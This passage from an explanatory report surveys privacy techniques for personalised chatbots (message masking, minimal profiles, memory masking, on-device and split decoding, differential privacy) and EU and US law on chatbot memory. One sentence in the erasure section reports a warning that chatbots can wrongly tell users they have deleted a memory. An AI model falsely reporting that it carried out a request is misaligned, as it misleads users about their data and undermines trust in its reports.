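| Presidio, a Microsoft tool that replaces identifiers | 39% | 51.0% |
| Llama 8B | 8% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | 12% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3B, trained for the job | 7% | 63.6% |
| Llama 8B, trained for the job | 6% | 68.0% |

On its own, the untrained Llama 8B succeeded 44.3% of the time, so delegation recovered much of the lost quality. But the best system still gave a worse answer than GPT-4o about a third of the time. Its 6% leakage could also add up over many messages, as the leaks in *CIMemories* did.

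The best system never leaked email addresses or credit card numbers, but it leaked religion 12% of the time, habits 10% and health 7%. The context often reveals these facts, which many people would most want to hide. In one of the paper's examples, a man wants help with a short description of himself and asks the software not to reveal that he likes the outdoors. The rewritten message still says that he enjoys "spending time outdoors".

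*Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that controlling privacy through conversation is flexible but often ambiguous. A user who sets the rule "keep my job quiet" may mean her employer's name, her profession, or the fact that she works at all.

Liu and colleagues built a similar system that itself selects what to protect. Its small local model found 72.7% of the sensitive details, and 40.5% of the sensitive details remained in the edited messages even when the system prioritised privacy. The 40.5% figure is hard to compare with the 6% above because it includes details that the answer needed, while Ramírez and colleagues counted only those that the rules required the software to hide. In a mode that favoured quality, 86.8% of answers were at least as good as the originals.

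### Fatigue, false reassurance and effort

Users could soon start dismissing a panel that appears before every sensitive message. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), on security and privacy notifications for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, notes that most earlier behavioural studies found that people dismiss such notices more often than their designers would want. One explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. The panel study could not test this because the students used the warnings in only one session.

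*Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested live warnings about risky chatbot answers, recommends focusing on serious concerns, avoiding redundant warnings and letting users adjust how often warnings appear. For Priya, this might mean a warning about her diagnosis but not about her manager's first name. The paper acknowledges that its tool creates a privacy risk by sending conversation data out for checking. A privacy warning that worked this way would expose the message it was meant to protect, so detection should run locally where possible.

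People can also trust a privacy tool too much. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and 11 publicly available tools. More than half of the papers didn't discuss their method's limits, and all 11 tools were for general chatbot use, not for a particular setting such as medicine. The paper argues that removing identifiers can create a "misplaced sense of safety" and lead people to share more than they otherwise would.

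Someone who sees six names turn into labels may assume that the rest of the message is safe. The studies don't measure whether this happens, but the panel study contains a possible case. One student stopped anonymising details after he had opted out of training and turned memory off, although neither setting prevents the provider from receiving the message. A panel could reduce this risk by stating what it doesn't check, but the students' panel warned that its list might be incomplete, and only one of them looked for more.

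A slider from "more private" to "more useful" may also mislead users, according to Ganesh and colleagues, because privacy doesn't vary along a single scale. In Priya's message, removing the mention of the drug does no harm if she wants an email, but it ruins the answer if she wants to know about side effects. It makes more sense to show her the edited message so that she can judge the particular change.

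People's sense of control can also differ from their trust. *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* examined chatbots that connect to other services, using two surveys about hypothetical situations with 486 participants, and interviews with 16 people. Participants sometimes trusted personalisation more when the connected services belonged to other companies. But when the chatbot shared data externally, they felt more in control if one company ran both the chatbot and the services. Designers may therefore need to offer separate choices about personalisation and sharing, and explain where the data goes. Feeling in control is poor evidence that less information is leaving the user's device.

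More choices also mean more work. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) describes privacy fatigue as exhaustion and a reduced willingness to manage privacy after repeated decisions, breaches and complex controls. The work is harder when a document concerns other people. Some students in the panel study weren't sure what a company or its customers would consider sensitive, and one admitted she was less careful with other people's contact details than with her own.

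Ganesh and colleagues want better privacy education, because users need to know a lot to use a tool flexible enough for every setting. They also recommend that developers take on some of the work by separating uses with very different privacy needs, and cite ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as examples. A separate health service can apply stricter rules to everything a user types there, including details that she and her software failed to remove.

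## How can a profile be kept small or out of the provider's reach?

Editing a message protects only the details in that message, but a provider that personalises its answers also draws on records it stored earlier. The provider can reduce this exposure by using fewer records for each answer or by storing them in less detail. Keeping the records where the provider can't read them gives stronger protection.

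### Stopping when another record adds little

Systems that retrieve a user's old records usually put a fixed number of them into every prompt, whether or not the question needs them. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents ENOUGH, a method that picks the number separately for each request.

A search first finds up to 20 candidate records, such as the user's old product reviews. A small program, the controller, starts with an empty profile and at each step either adds one record or stops, possibly before adding any. It estimates how much each remaining record would add to those already chosen, because records can overlap. If one review shows that the user rarely gives five stars, for example, another that shows the same thing adds little. Once the controller stops, the language model writes a single answer.

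A profile earns credit for raising the probability that the model gives to what the user really wrote or chose. It earns extra credit if the user's own records help more than similar records from other people. Without this comparison, the method could mistake a good example of how to do the task for information about the user. ENOUGH aims for what Liu and colleagues call minimal sufficiency:

choose the S with the lowest c(S), provided that U(S) ≥ U* − t

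- **S** is a selection of records in a particular order.
- **U(S)** is the credit that the selection earns.
- **U\*** is the highest credit that any selection from the candidates could earn.
- **t** is the small loss that the designer will accept.
- **c(S)** is the number of tokens that the records add to the prompt, divided by a constant.

There are about 670 billion ways to pick and order ten records out of 20, too many to check. For requests where they already had the user's real output, the researchers searched a small part of these possibilities and trained the controller to predict which choices would maximise U(S) − λc(S). The number λ sets how much credit a record must add to justify its length.

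They also tested profiles of fixed length on six tasks, which included predicting a user's product ratings and paraphrasing tweets in the user's style.

| Records in the prompt | Quality index | Added tokens | Cases where the profile made the output worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

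Output quality peaked at five records, and a single record gave more than half of the improvement. Going from five to ten lowered quality and raised the share of cases in which the profile made the output worse, from 23.2% to 31.7%.

ENOUGH's profiles averaged 510 tokens, compared with 905 for the strongest rival method, and its outputs scored 3.5 points higher on a separate quality index. Its decisions about when to stop adding records were useful but far from perfect. When the researchers made it add three more records after it had stopped, the output got worse in 35.9% of cases. Adding the best available next record improved the output in 28.2% of cases, though the researchers could identify that record only because they had the real output.

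Giving the model another user's whole profile lowered output quality by only 2%. The user's own records did contribute something, since the swap removed almost 90% of the profile's benefit when the researchers measured the probability of the user's real output. But the finished outputs were nearly as good, so tasks like these give a weak reason to store a long personal history.

ENOUGH minimises the length of the prompt, not the amount of sensitive information in it. "I have epilepsy" takes only a few tokens, while a harmless review of a kettle may take 200, so if both would help equally, the length penalty makes the system more likely to choose the diagnosis. A designer could replace the token count with a sensitivity score, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. The system also has to keep the user's full history searchable, and it searches that history even when the controller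 chooses nothing. The provider may therefore collect just as much as before. The privacy benefit comes when the model writes its response, because a prompt with fewer private facts leaves fewer for the model to include by mistake in, for example, an email.

### Sharing categories instead of browsing history

A profile can also hold less detail. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the web pages a person visits and lets her choose how much detail to share with an AI agent. She can share the pages' titles, addresses and summaries; keywords taken from the pages; or only categories from a fixed list. If she has been reading about a particular winery, an agent that receives only the categories might learn just that she is interested in wine.

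The researchers tested this with a travel-planning agent. Eight people in Japan browsed the web as 20 invented characters, visiting 50 to 110 pages for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the travel plans and also scored them from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the character's tastes, offered something new and gave valid reasons.

| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 |
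| Name, address, gender, age and date of birth | 3.30 |
| The same, plus categories from a list of 26 | 3.73 |
| The same, plus categories from a list of 256 | 3.96 |
| The same, plus categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 |
| The same, plus keywords (best version) | 4.27 |
| The same, plus detailed browsing history | 4.32 |

The finest categories reached 97.2% of the score for detailed history. This percentage overstates their contribution, because basic account details alone reached 76%. The categories captured about 88% of the improvement that browsing data added to those details, which is still a good result for much coarser data.

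The categories' privacy benefit is less clear. A fixed list can't leak an unexpected name, but it can include sensitive subjects. A combination of categories can also be distinctive. Ten categories from a list of 810 could carry up to 75 bits of information, more than twice the amount needed to identify one person in the world, although real interests overlap and would reveal less. In this experiment, the agent also received the person's name and address, so it had little need to infer her identity from the categories.

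The scores are also only a rough guide to what travellers would like. The judge model was given the detailed history, so it may have favoured plans built from the same text, and its ratings correlated only moderately with those of eight human raters (0.45 to 0.53). Maeda and colleagues summarised the pages with a small model suitable for a user's own computer, but they used OpenAI's cloud-based GPT-5 nano, as a stand-in for future small models, to turn the summaries into categories. Until a local model can do this second step well, a user who wants to hide her history from one company with this design would have to show it to another.

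### Removing a person's writing style

Old messages can identify their author even without names or places, because people differ in their vocabulary, punctuation and slang. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) tested how removing these signals with software affects personalisation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the past tweets of 250 people and had it paraphrase another tweet to suit each person. Two other language models then compared its version with the dataset's human-written reference and picked the more personalised one.

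With the original tweets as a profile, the judges picked Claude's version 49.7% of the time, so it was about as convincing as the reference. The researchers then had Claude rewrite the profiles in formal prose and remove ages, cultural references, details of personal life and niche interests. Gemini checked the rewrites and sent some back to be redone. With the rewritten profiles, the judges picked Claude's version only 13.0% of the time, even though they found that 94.8% of the profiles had kept their meaning.

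The cleaning removed style much more effectively than facts. The share of profiles with slang or other informal language fell from 98.8% to zero, but the share with details of the person's private life fell only from 81.6% to 48.4%. A user who wants help writing posts in her own voice would lose most of the benefit, while private details such as her divorce might remain in the profile. The method suits someone who wants relevant recommendations and doesn't care whether the chatbot writes like her.

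Arefin and Hammad did not try to identify people from the cleaned profiles, so they measured the loss of personalisation but not the gain in anonymity. The two judges also disagreed about the size of that loss, with one picking Claude's version 22.4% of the time and the other 3.6%. As in Puda, cloud models processed the original text to clean it.

### Masking what a memory contains

Cloud memory can sometimes work without the user's exact details. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the masking of single messages to a chatbot's long-term memory. A small model on the user's device replaces each sensitive detail with a label for its type, such as EMAIL-1. The provider stores and searches memories with these labels, while the list of real values stays on the device.

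The system sorts information into four levels:

- **Level 1:** ordinary tastes and habits, which it never masks.
- **Level 2:** details that can identify or locate someone, such as names and addresses.
- **Level 3:** information that could do serious harm, such as medical and financial records.
- **Level 4:** secrets that a thief could use at once, such as passwords and verification codes.

Users choose whether to mask levels 2 to 4, levels 3 and 4, or only level 4. For Priya, the nurse in the earlier example, the provider might store "has HEALTH-CONDITION-1 and wants no night shifts", which would be enough to help with her rota. She would still have to leave her medicine's name unmasked to ask about its side effects.

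Chen and colleagues tested the method on three memory systems with questions about 40 synthetic users. The table gives the share of correct answers when the software masked levels 2 to 4.

| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Labels that give the type | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |
| Labels without a type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
| Asterisks, with nothing restored | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

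Typed labels such as EMAIL-1 lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on both sets of questions. A memory system can match such a label to a question about an email address, but it can't do much with asterisks. Good detection improved answers as well as privacy. When GPT-5.2 did the masking instead of the specialised model, accuracy with Mem0 fell to 32.2%.

The privacy results are harder to interpret. The best detector had 87% recall on the synthetic conversations, but that score counts both finding the private text and assigning it the right level and type, so it doesn't mean that 13% of private details reached the cloud. Nobody tested what an attacker could infer from the labels and surrounding text in the stored memories. The detector took about two seconds per message on these conversations using a data-centre graphics chip, so it would probably be slower on a phone.

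MemPrivacy masks a detail according to its type. SP-Mem, which Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) present in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, also considers the task. It puts masked or generalised facts in a searchable memory and keeps the exact values in a separate store. For each request, it works out what the task requires. A dinner recommendation, for example, may need the user's tastes but not her home address. If the task needs an exact value, the system asks her permission and then retrieves only that value. If she refuses, it works with the masked memory. This comes closer to contextual integrity than a fixed list of sensitive topics does, because the task determines whether a fact is available.

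The test of SP-Mem used 100 synthetic users and 5,400 requests. Where a task needed only preferences, 0.33% of its answers contained an exact private value, compared with 16% when the model received the user's full history. When users had refused permission, private values still appeared in just over 1% of answers. SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where the task needed private information, depending on the language model.

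These figures count only exact values, so an answer that mentioned "a heart condition" instead of the precise diagnosis would not count as exposure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that generalised facts may still identify someone. Their separate store controls how the assistant uses information but doesn't limit what the provider can read. In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built the memories from the original conversations. MemPrivacy keeps sensitive values from the provider if its detector finds and masks them, whereas a company running both of SP-Mem's stores would hold everything.

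### Running the model on the user's device

*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) describes a basic limitation of masking. If a disguised profile is good enough to personalise answers, the provider can also use it to predict the user's views. The provider could ask its own model what she would think of a political candidate or a loan offer, without involving her. Preventing this requires withholding the profile from the provider, even in disguised form.

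The simplest way to keep a profile out of the provider's reach is to run the whole chatbot on the user's phone or computer. The device stores and searches the profile and writes the answer, so the provider receives nothing. The user still has to trust the device, its operating system and the chatbot app, and to check whether the app sends data elsewhere. It may pass difficult questions to a cloud model, send search terms to a website or back up its data to a server, and any of these can carry personal information off the device.

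The main drawback of running a model on the user's own device is lower quality, because the memory and computing power of ordinary devices limit the model's size. In Salemi and Zamani's tests on questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, a small model with access to the user's history did worse on average than a model three to five times larger without it. Running the larger model locally took 32.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most laptops have. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and both small models and the large ones users compare them with keep improving.

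Running a model locally also does not stop information from leaving the device in the model's output, such as an email it writes or a booking it makes as an agent.

### Protected hardware in the cloud

Another approach is to send the profile to a large cloud model that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. The hardware encrypts this area's memory and is designed to stop the server's operators and other software from reading its contents.

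Before sending anything, the user's device has to check that it is dealing with such a machine. This process, known as remote attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
2. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the device encrypts the user's message and profile with a key that only the protected area can use.
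4. The model decrypts them inside the protected area, writes the answer and sends it back encrypted.

Ordinary website encryption, by contrast, protects a message in transit but lets the company's servers read it on arrival. Protected hardware can also run a full-sized model with the complete profile, so privacy need not make the answers worse.

The user no longer has to rely on the provider's promise not to look at her data, but she still has to trust the hardware and software. The chip maker must have designed the hardware properly and kept its signing keys safe. The approved software must not save her data or send it elsewhere. Independent experts need to be able to inspect the code for such behaviour, because a fingerprint only proves which program is running. The app on her device must also carry out the check. Attackers may still learn something from the timing of a computation or its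 pattern of memory use, or by physically tampering with the machine.

In principle, homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Salemi and Zamani reject it as impractical for language models, since it often makes them more than 1,000 times slower and no major provider supports it.

### A personalised answer without sending the profile

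Salemi and Zamani's own proposal from January 2026, called P³, divides the writing between two models. A large model on the provider's server receives the question but no personal information. A small model on the user's device has the question and the ten most relevant records from her history. They produce the answer together:

1. The server drafts the next ten tokens.
2. For each token in turn, the device compares the probability that its own model gives to that token with the probability of its favourite alternative.
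3. If the ratio is at least 0.05, the device accepts the token. Otherwise it substitutes its favourite and discards the rest of the draft.
4. The device sends the accepted text back, and the server continues from there.

Suppose a user with a peanut allergy asks for a noodle recipe, and a large model on the server begins "Make a quick peanut sauce". The small model on her device, which has her allergy in its context window, gives "peanut" a probability of 0.01 and "sesame" 0.40. The ratio of the two is 0.025, so the device changes the word to "sesame", and the server continues from there. The small model replaces words where the personal facts matter, and in the tests it supplied 9.2% of the tokens.

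Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how well they covered the points that mattered to the person who asked.

| | Qwen models | Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with history | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Large model on the server, no history | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P³ | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model on the server, with history | 0.492 | 0.640 |

P³ scored 90% to 96% as high as a large model given the user's history, depending on the subject. As with Puda, much of that score was achievable without personal data. P³ achieved 56% of the large model's improvement from the history with the Qwen models and 43% with the Gemma models.

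The provider still receives the question and the text of the answer. Salemi and Zamani tested what it could learn from them, using 200 cases per attack. When another language model tried to pick the user's history out of five similar ones, it succeeded 22.5% of the time from the question alone and 24% with P³, compared with 20% by guessing. When it chose between five possible values for a trait such as religion or occupation, it was right 55% of the time from the question alone and 58.5% with P³. In both tests, the question revealed more than the personalised answer added.

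The added leakage was three cases in one test and seven in the other, too few to measure it precisely. The attacks also used only the question and the finished answer, whereas a provider running P³ would have its own rejected drafts too, and could notice that the device had replaced "peanut" with "sesame". One such correction could reflect taste, but a provider that collected them over months might well infer an allergy.

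The filter on what the device sends back is also narrow. In the tests, it replaced patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth with a marker. A diagnosis has no such pattern, so if the small model wrote "because of your epilepsy", those words would go to the server unless the user had added "epilepsy" to a list of forbidden terms, which the design allows. The user therefore has to trust the local software to keep sensitive facts out of the answer, and the provider not to analyse the corrections.

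P³ isn't ready for everyday use. An answer took 23.6 seconds on average, including 4.9 seconds for the device's share of the work, and both models ran on data-centre chips. Salemi and Zamani tested only open models because the commercial services did not let outside software interrupt an answer and resume it from the corrected text.

### Limiting what other people can learn

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output of a calculation. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O:

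Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a chatbot company wants to publish how many of its users have asked about epilepsy. If it adds the right amount of random noise to the count, the result will still be roughly right, but nobody can tell from it whether Priya was among those users, even with everyone else's data. Masking can't guarantee this, because its protection depends on which other facts an observer can combine with the masked text.

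The same limit would ruin a personalised answer, because personalisation requires a user's data to strongly affect her own answers, which differential privacy prevents. Imagine that a chatbot includes peanuts in 20% of its noodle recipes for people without an allergy, and that one user's record changes from "no allergy" to "peanut allergy". If her answers had to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, this change could reduce the chance of a peanut recipe by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. She would still get peanuts at least 7.4% of the time. To reduce the chance to one in 1,000, the designer would have to raise ε to about 5.3. Some answers could then be 200 times as likely with one record as with the other, which is very weak protection.

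Joint differential privacy removes the conflict by leaving her own answers out of the limit. For each user i, it compares two databases that differ only in i's data, and looks at the answers that everybody else receives:

Pr[A(D)₋ᵢ is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′)₋ᵢ is in O] + δ

The symbol A(D)₋ᵢ stands for all the answers except those to user i. User i's allergy can now keep peanuts out of her own recipes completely, while other users can learn almost nothing about her from their own recipes, even if they pool them.

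A company could apply this to the learned user codes described earlier, in which each user's code is a blend of shared components. It would train the shared components and the model with differential privacy, capping how far any one person's ratings can move the weights and adding noise to each update. It would then compute each user's blend, without noise, from the finished components and her own ratings. Her ratings would affect other people only through the shared part, which the privacy guarantee covers. However, the noise may prevent the shared part from capturing tastes that only a few users have.

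The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Some systems protect each sentence separately, so if a user repeats a fact in 20 sentences, the factor e^ε can grow to e^(20ε), which weakens the protection for that fact. Arefin and Hammad cite research in which language models with sentence-level differential privacy still leaked about 3% of the personal identifiers in their training data.

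Joint differential privacy does not hide users' data from the company that runs the system. A chatbot that keeps each user's memory separate and never trains on it satisfies the definition perfectly (ε = 0), because nobody's data affects anyone else's answers. The provider can still read every memory. The definition also assumes that only the user sees her answers. If the chatbot writes an email that mentions her divorce and she sends it to her landlord, he learns of the divorce from an answer that the guarantee does not cover.

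## What does data protection law require of personalised chatbots?

A provider that can read every memory still has legal duties about what it keeps and why. In the EU, most of these duties come from *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR. It covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The GDPR predates chatbots with memories by years, so how it applies to them depends on general principles and a few court rulings.

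### A memory nobody asked for

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot about the side effects of lamotrigine and, a week later, how long people have to wait before driving after a seizure. She never mentions a diagnosis, but the chatbot saves the entry "User has epilepsy".

When a chatbot saves a fact about a user, the controller is legally responsible. This is the person or organisation that "determines the purposes and means" of the processing. The user didn't decide to store the fact, and the model that wrote it down can't be legally responsible. A company that designs a memory feature and lets it save facts automatically meets the definition of a controller. If the user's employer supplied the chatbot, the employer may be the controller, with the chatbot company acting on its behalf.

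Saving the entry probably counts as profiling. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines this as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as health or personal preferences. The software inferred something about her health from her questions. If she had picked "short answers" from a menu, it would only have recorded her choice. The slider that moves by itself, described earlier, would probably be profiling too, because it predicts her preferences from her behaviour. The GDPR doesn't ban profiling in general. Its strictest rule on profiling, Article 22, concerns fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and few chatbot answers have such effects.

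Article 5 of the European Union's regulation requires companies to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not reuse them in incompatible ways. She asked her questions to get advice about a medicine, but the company may want to use the entry to personalise later answers, select ads or train models. It has to justify each of these uses separately. Article 6(4) lists what to consider when a company reuses data without consent, including the context in which it collected them, how sensitive they are and how the reuse could affect the person. These criteria are close to contextual integrity. Using her epilepsy to select an insurance ad would be very hard to defend under them.

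### Does an inferred illness count as health data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies. Health data include any personal data that reveal someone's health status, and three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest that Article 9 also covers inferences.

The first, Case C-184/20 (2022), concerned a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court held that Article 9 applied because readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not itself sensitive. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that Article 9's prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data,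 even if the customer might be buying for someone else.

On this reasoning, "User has epilepsy" is health data even if the woman is a nurse who was asking about a patient. Her original questions are less clearly health data. *Lindenapotheke* suggests they might be, although asking about a drug is weaker evidence of an illness than ordering it. If every message that supports a medical guess counts as health data, most long chat histories contain special-category data. None of the three cases involved a chatbot.

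### What would make the entry lawful?

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A commercial chatbot will normally rely on consent, on necessity for its contract with the user, or on "legitimate interests" that the user's interests don't override. Health data also need an exception under Article 9, which has none for ordinary contracts or legitimate interests. For a consumer chatbot, the obvious exception is explicit consent.

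The GDPR defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. A memory switch that is on by default can't meet this definition. Someone who types a diagnosis to get advice hasn't thereby agreed to have it stored. Asking "Save that you have epilepsy, so future answers can take it into account?" would come much closer to obtaining valid consent. Claude's default of leaving health out of memory until the user opts in fits the rule better than saving it automatically, though a single opt-in covering all sensitive topics may not be specific enough.

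Even with consent, Article 5 limits data to what is necessary for the purpose, so the company has to consider less intrusive options:

| Purpose | Less intrusive option |
|---|---|
| Avoid overnight flights in travel plans | An instruction that gives no reason |
| Check whether two medicines interact | Ask what she takes when the subject comes up |
| Warn her about a risk she wouldn't think to mention | A short entry that she confirms and that expires |

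Only the last purpose gives a good reason to store the diagnosis, and even then the company doesn't need to keep every conversation that led to it.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their products, by design and by default. In doing so, they must consider "the state of the art" and "the cost of implementation", so as masking and on-device storage become cheaper and more reliable, controllers will find it harder to justify not using them. By default, they may process only the data needed for each purpose, which limits how much they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it.

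### Seeing, correcting and deleting the entry

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles users to a copy of their personal data, including anything the company has inferred about them. A memory summary that leaves out details does not meet this requirement. The ChatGPT users in Karnam and colleagues' study used their right of access to obtain their data.

Saved memories are also easier to correct or delete than information in a model's weights. Loomba and Leong note that these memories are usually kept in searchable storage, like a customer database. They give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery because a friend loves sponge cake, and the system then infers that the user is no longer allergic. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected, so a wrong inference like this is a legal problem as well as a danger to the user.

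Article 17 gives her a right to erasure in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data, when it processed them unlawfully, or when she withdraws consent and it has no other legal basis. The right has exceptions, such as for legal claims. If the entry depends on her consent, withdrawing that consent should remove the entry from memory, not just hide it from her settings page. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends testing whether a chatbot has deleted a memory or only temporarily suppressed it. It also warns that chatbots can wrongly tell users they have carried out a request. Deleting the entry through the settings is therefore safer than asking the chatbot to forget it.

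### Personalised advertising after *Schrems v Meta*

The Court's main ruling on data minimisation in personalised advertising came from a dispute between Facebook's owner, Meta, and the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024), he accepted Facebook's new terms in 2018 and then regularly received ads aimed at gay people. Meta could track visits to other organisations' websites, including those of political parties and sites for a gay audience, through small pieces of code on their pages.

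In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data minimisation prevents a company from pooling all the data it has gathered about someone and using it to target ads without a time limit or any distinction between kinds of data. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, the court reasoned that keeping data for ads without a time limit interferes disproportionately with users' rights. It also reasoned that a company may not collect data indiscriminately and must leave out whatever is not strictly necessary for the ads, and that Article 25 of the GDPR requires the company to apply these limits by default.

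The Court left national judges to decide how long Meta could reasonably keep data, but it ruled out unlimited use. The limit also applies when users agree to personalised ads, according to noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement from the privacy group Schrems founded. PPC Land likewise reports that data minimisation applies whatever legal basis a company relies on.

A chatbot that used a user's whole history to select ads, with no time limit and no special treatment of health data, would come very close to what the Court prohibited. Social networks are only an example in the ruling, so being a different kind of service would not by itself exempt a chatbot provider.

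The ruling applies less directly to memory used only to improve answers. The same principle applies, but what is necessary depends on the purpose, and a provider can argue that an old conversation is more useful for answering a question than for advertising. The judgment also sets no maximum retention period. Still, a memory that never expires and doesn't distinguish sensitive data, such as an epilepsy diagnosis, from other data has both features that the Court objected to.

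The second part of the judgment concerned a public panel discussion at which Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation. Article 9 has an exception for information people have "manifestly made public", but the Court held that his remark did not let Meta process other data about his orientation for ads. datenrecht.ch criticises the Court for reading the exception narrowly. A private chat isn't public, so the exception will rarely help a chatbot provider. Even if the woman in Lyon discussed her epilepsy on a podcast, the provider couldn't rely on that to search her chats for signs of seizures.

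### Regulators' guidance and enforcement

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been among the most active on chatbots. In January 2025, it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after finding that the company had not adequately explained what data it collected and where it stored it. In May 2025, it announced a €5 million fine for Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing personal data, had given users inadequate information and had no effective age checks. The case is relevant to chatbot memory because Replika invites intimate conversations, but the Garante did not settle how much a companion chatbot may remember.

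The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. The company must also show that it needs the personal data and that users' rights don't outweigh its interest. France's regulator, the CNIL, took a similar approach in its June 2025 guidance on developing AI systems. Both documents cover building models more than remembering individual users.

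The UK's Information Commissioner's Office came closer to addressing memory in a January 2026 report on AI agents. It warned that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly, process more information than a task needs, and infer special-category data unintentionally. It also noted that personal assistants gather a lot of information about a person in one place. The report explores future technology and is not binding, but UK law still follows the GDPR closely on these points.

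### Amendments pending in late 2026

The EU has not yet adopted the changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Parliament approved separate changes to the EU's AI Act in June, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports.

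A discussion note from the Council of the EU describes one proposal as concerning the use of legitimate interest as a basis for "the development and operation of AI systems". "Operation" could include a chatbot's memory. noyb's *AI* reads the text agreed by member states as a presumption that companies' interests in using or training AI outweigh people's right to data protection, with no need to ask for consent. White describes the change more neutrally, as clarifying the lawful ground for processing while keeping safeguards. noyb is campaigning against the proposal and may be too pessimistic, but a presumption in companies' favour would make broad profiles easier to defend.

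It would not be enough to make the epilepsy entry lawful, because health data also need an Article 9 exception. The Commission proposed a new exception for AI in 2025, on condition that companies try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they find, unless removal would take disproportionate effort. This exception suits stray medical details in training data much better than a memory feature designed to keep them. White reports that the member states' version also covers sensitive data in AI training. The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, so a company couldn't use that change to take its profiles outside the GDPR.

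### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't normally apply when someone describes her symptoms to a consumer chatbot.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023, it required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. A chatbot company that broke a similar promise about memories would risk similar action. If its policy openly allowed the sharing, the FTC would have to argue that the sharing was unfair, which is usually harder than showing deception. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their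 companion chatbots made money and used personal information from conversations. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not find that the companies had broken the law.

Several states go further. California has a general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and so does Maryland. Washington has a law that specifically protects health data, and Utah has one that regulates chatbots offering something like therapy.

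| State law | In force since | Covers an inferred illness? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (CCPA) | 2020 | Yes, if the company uses the inference to profile someone | Rights to see and correct data, and to limit some uses of sensitive data |
| Washington | 2024 | Yes | Consent, unless the data are necessary for a service the user requested |
| Maryland | 2025 | Yes, if the company uses it to identify her health status | Sensitive data only if strictly necessary for a requested service; no sale |
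| Utah | 2025 | Protects users' messages and identifiable health information | No use of messages to target ads, except for the chatbot itself |

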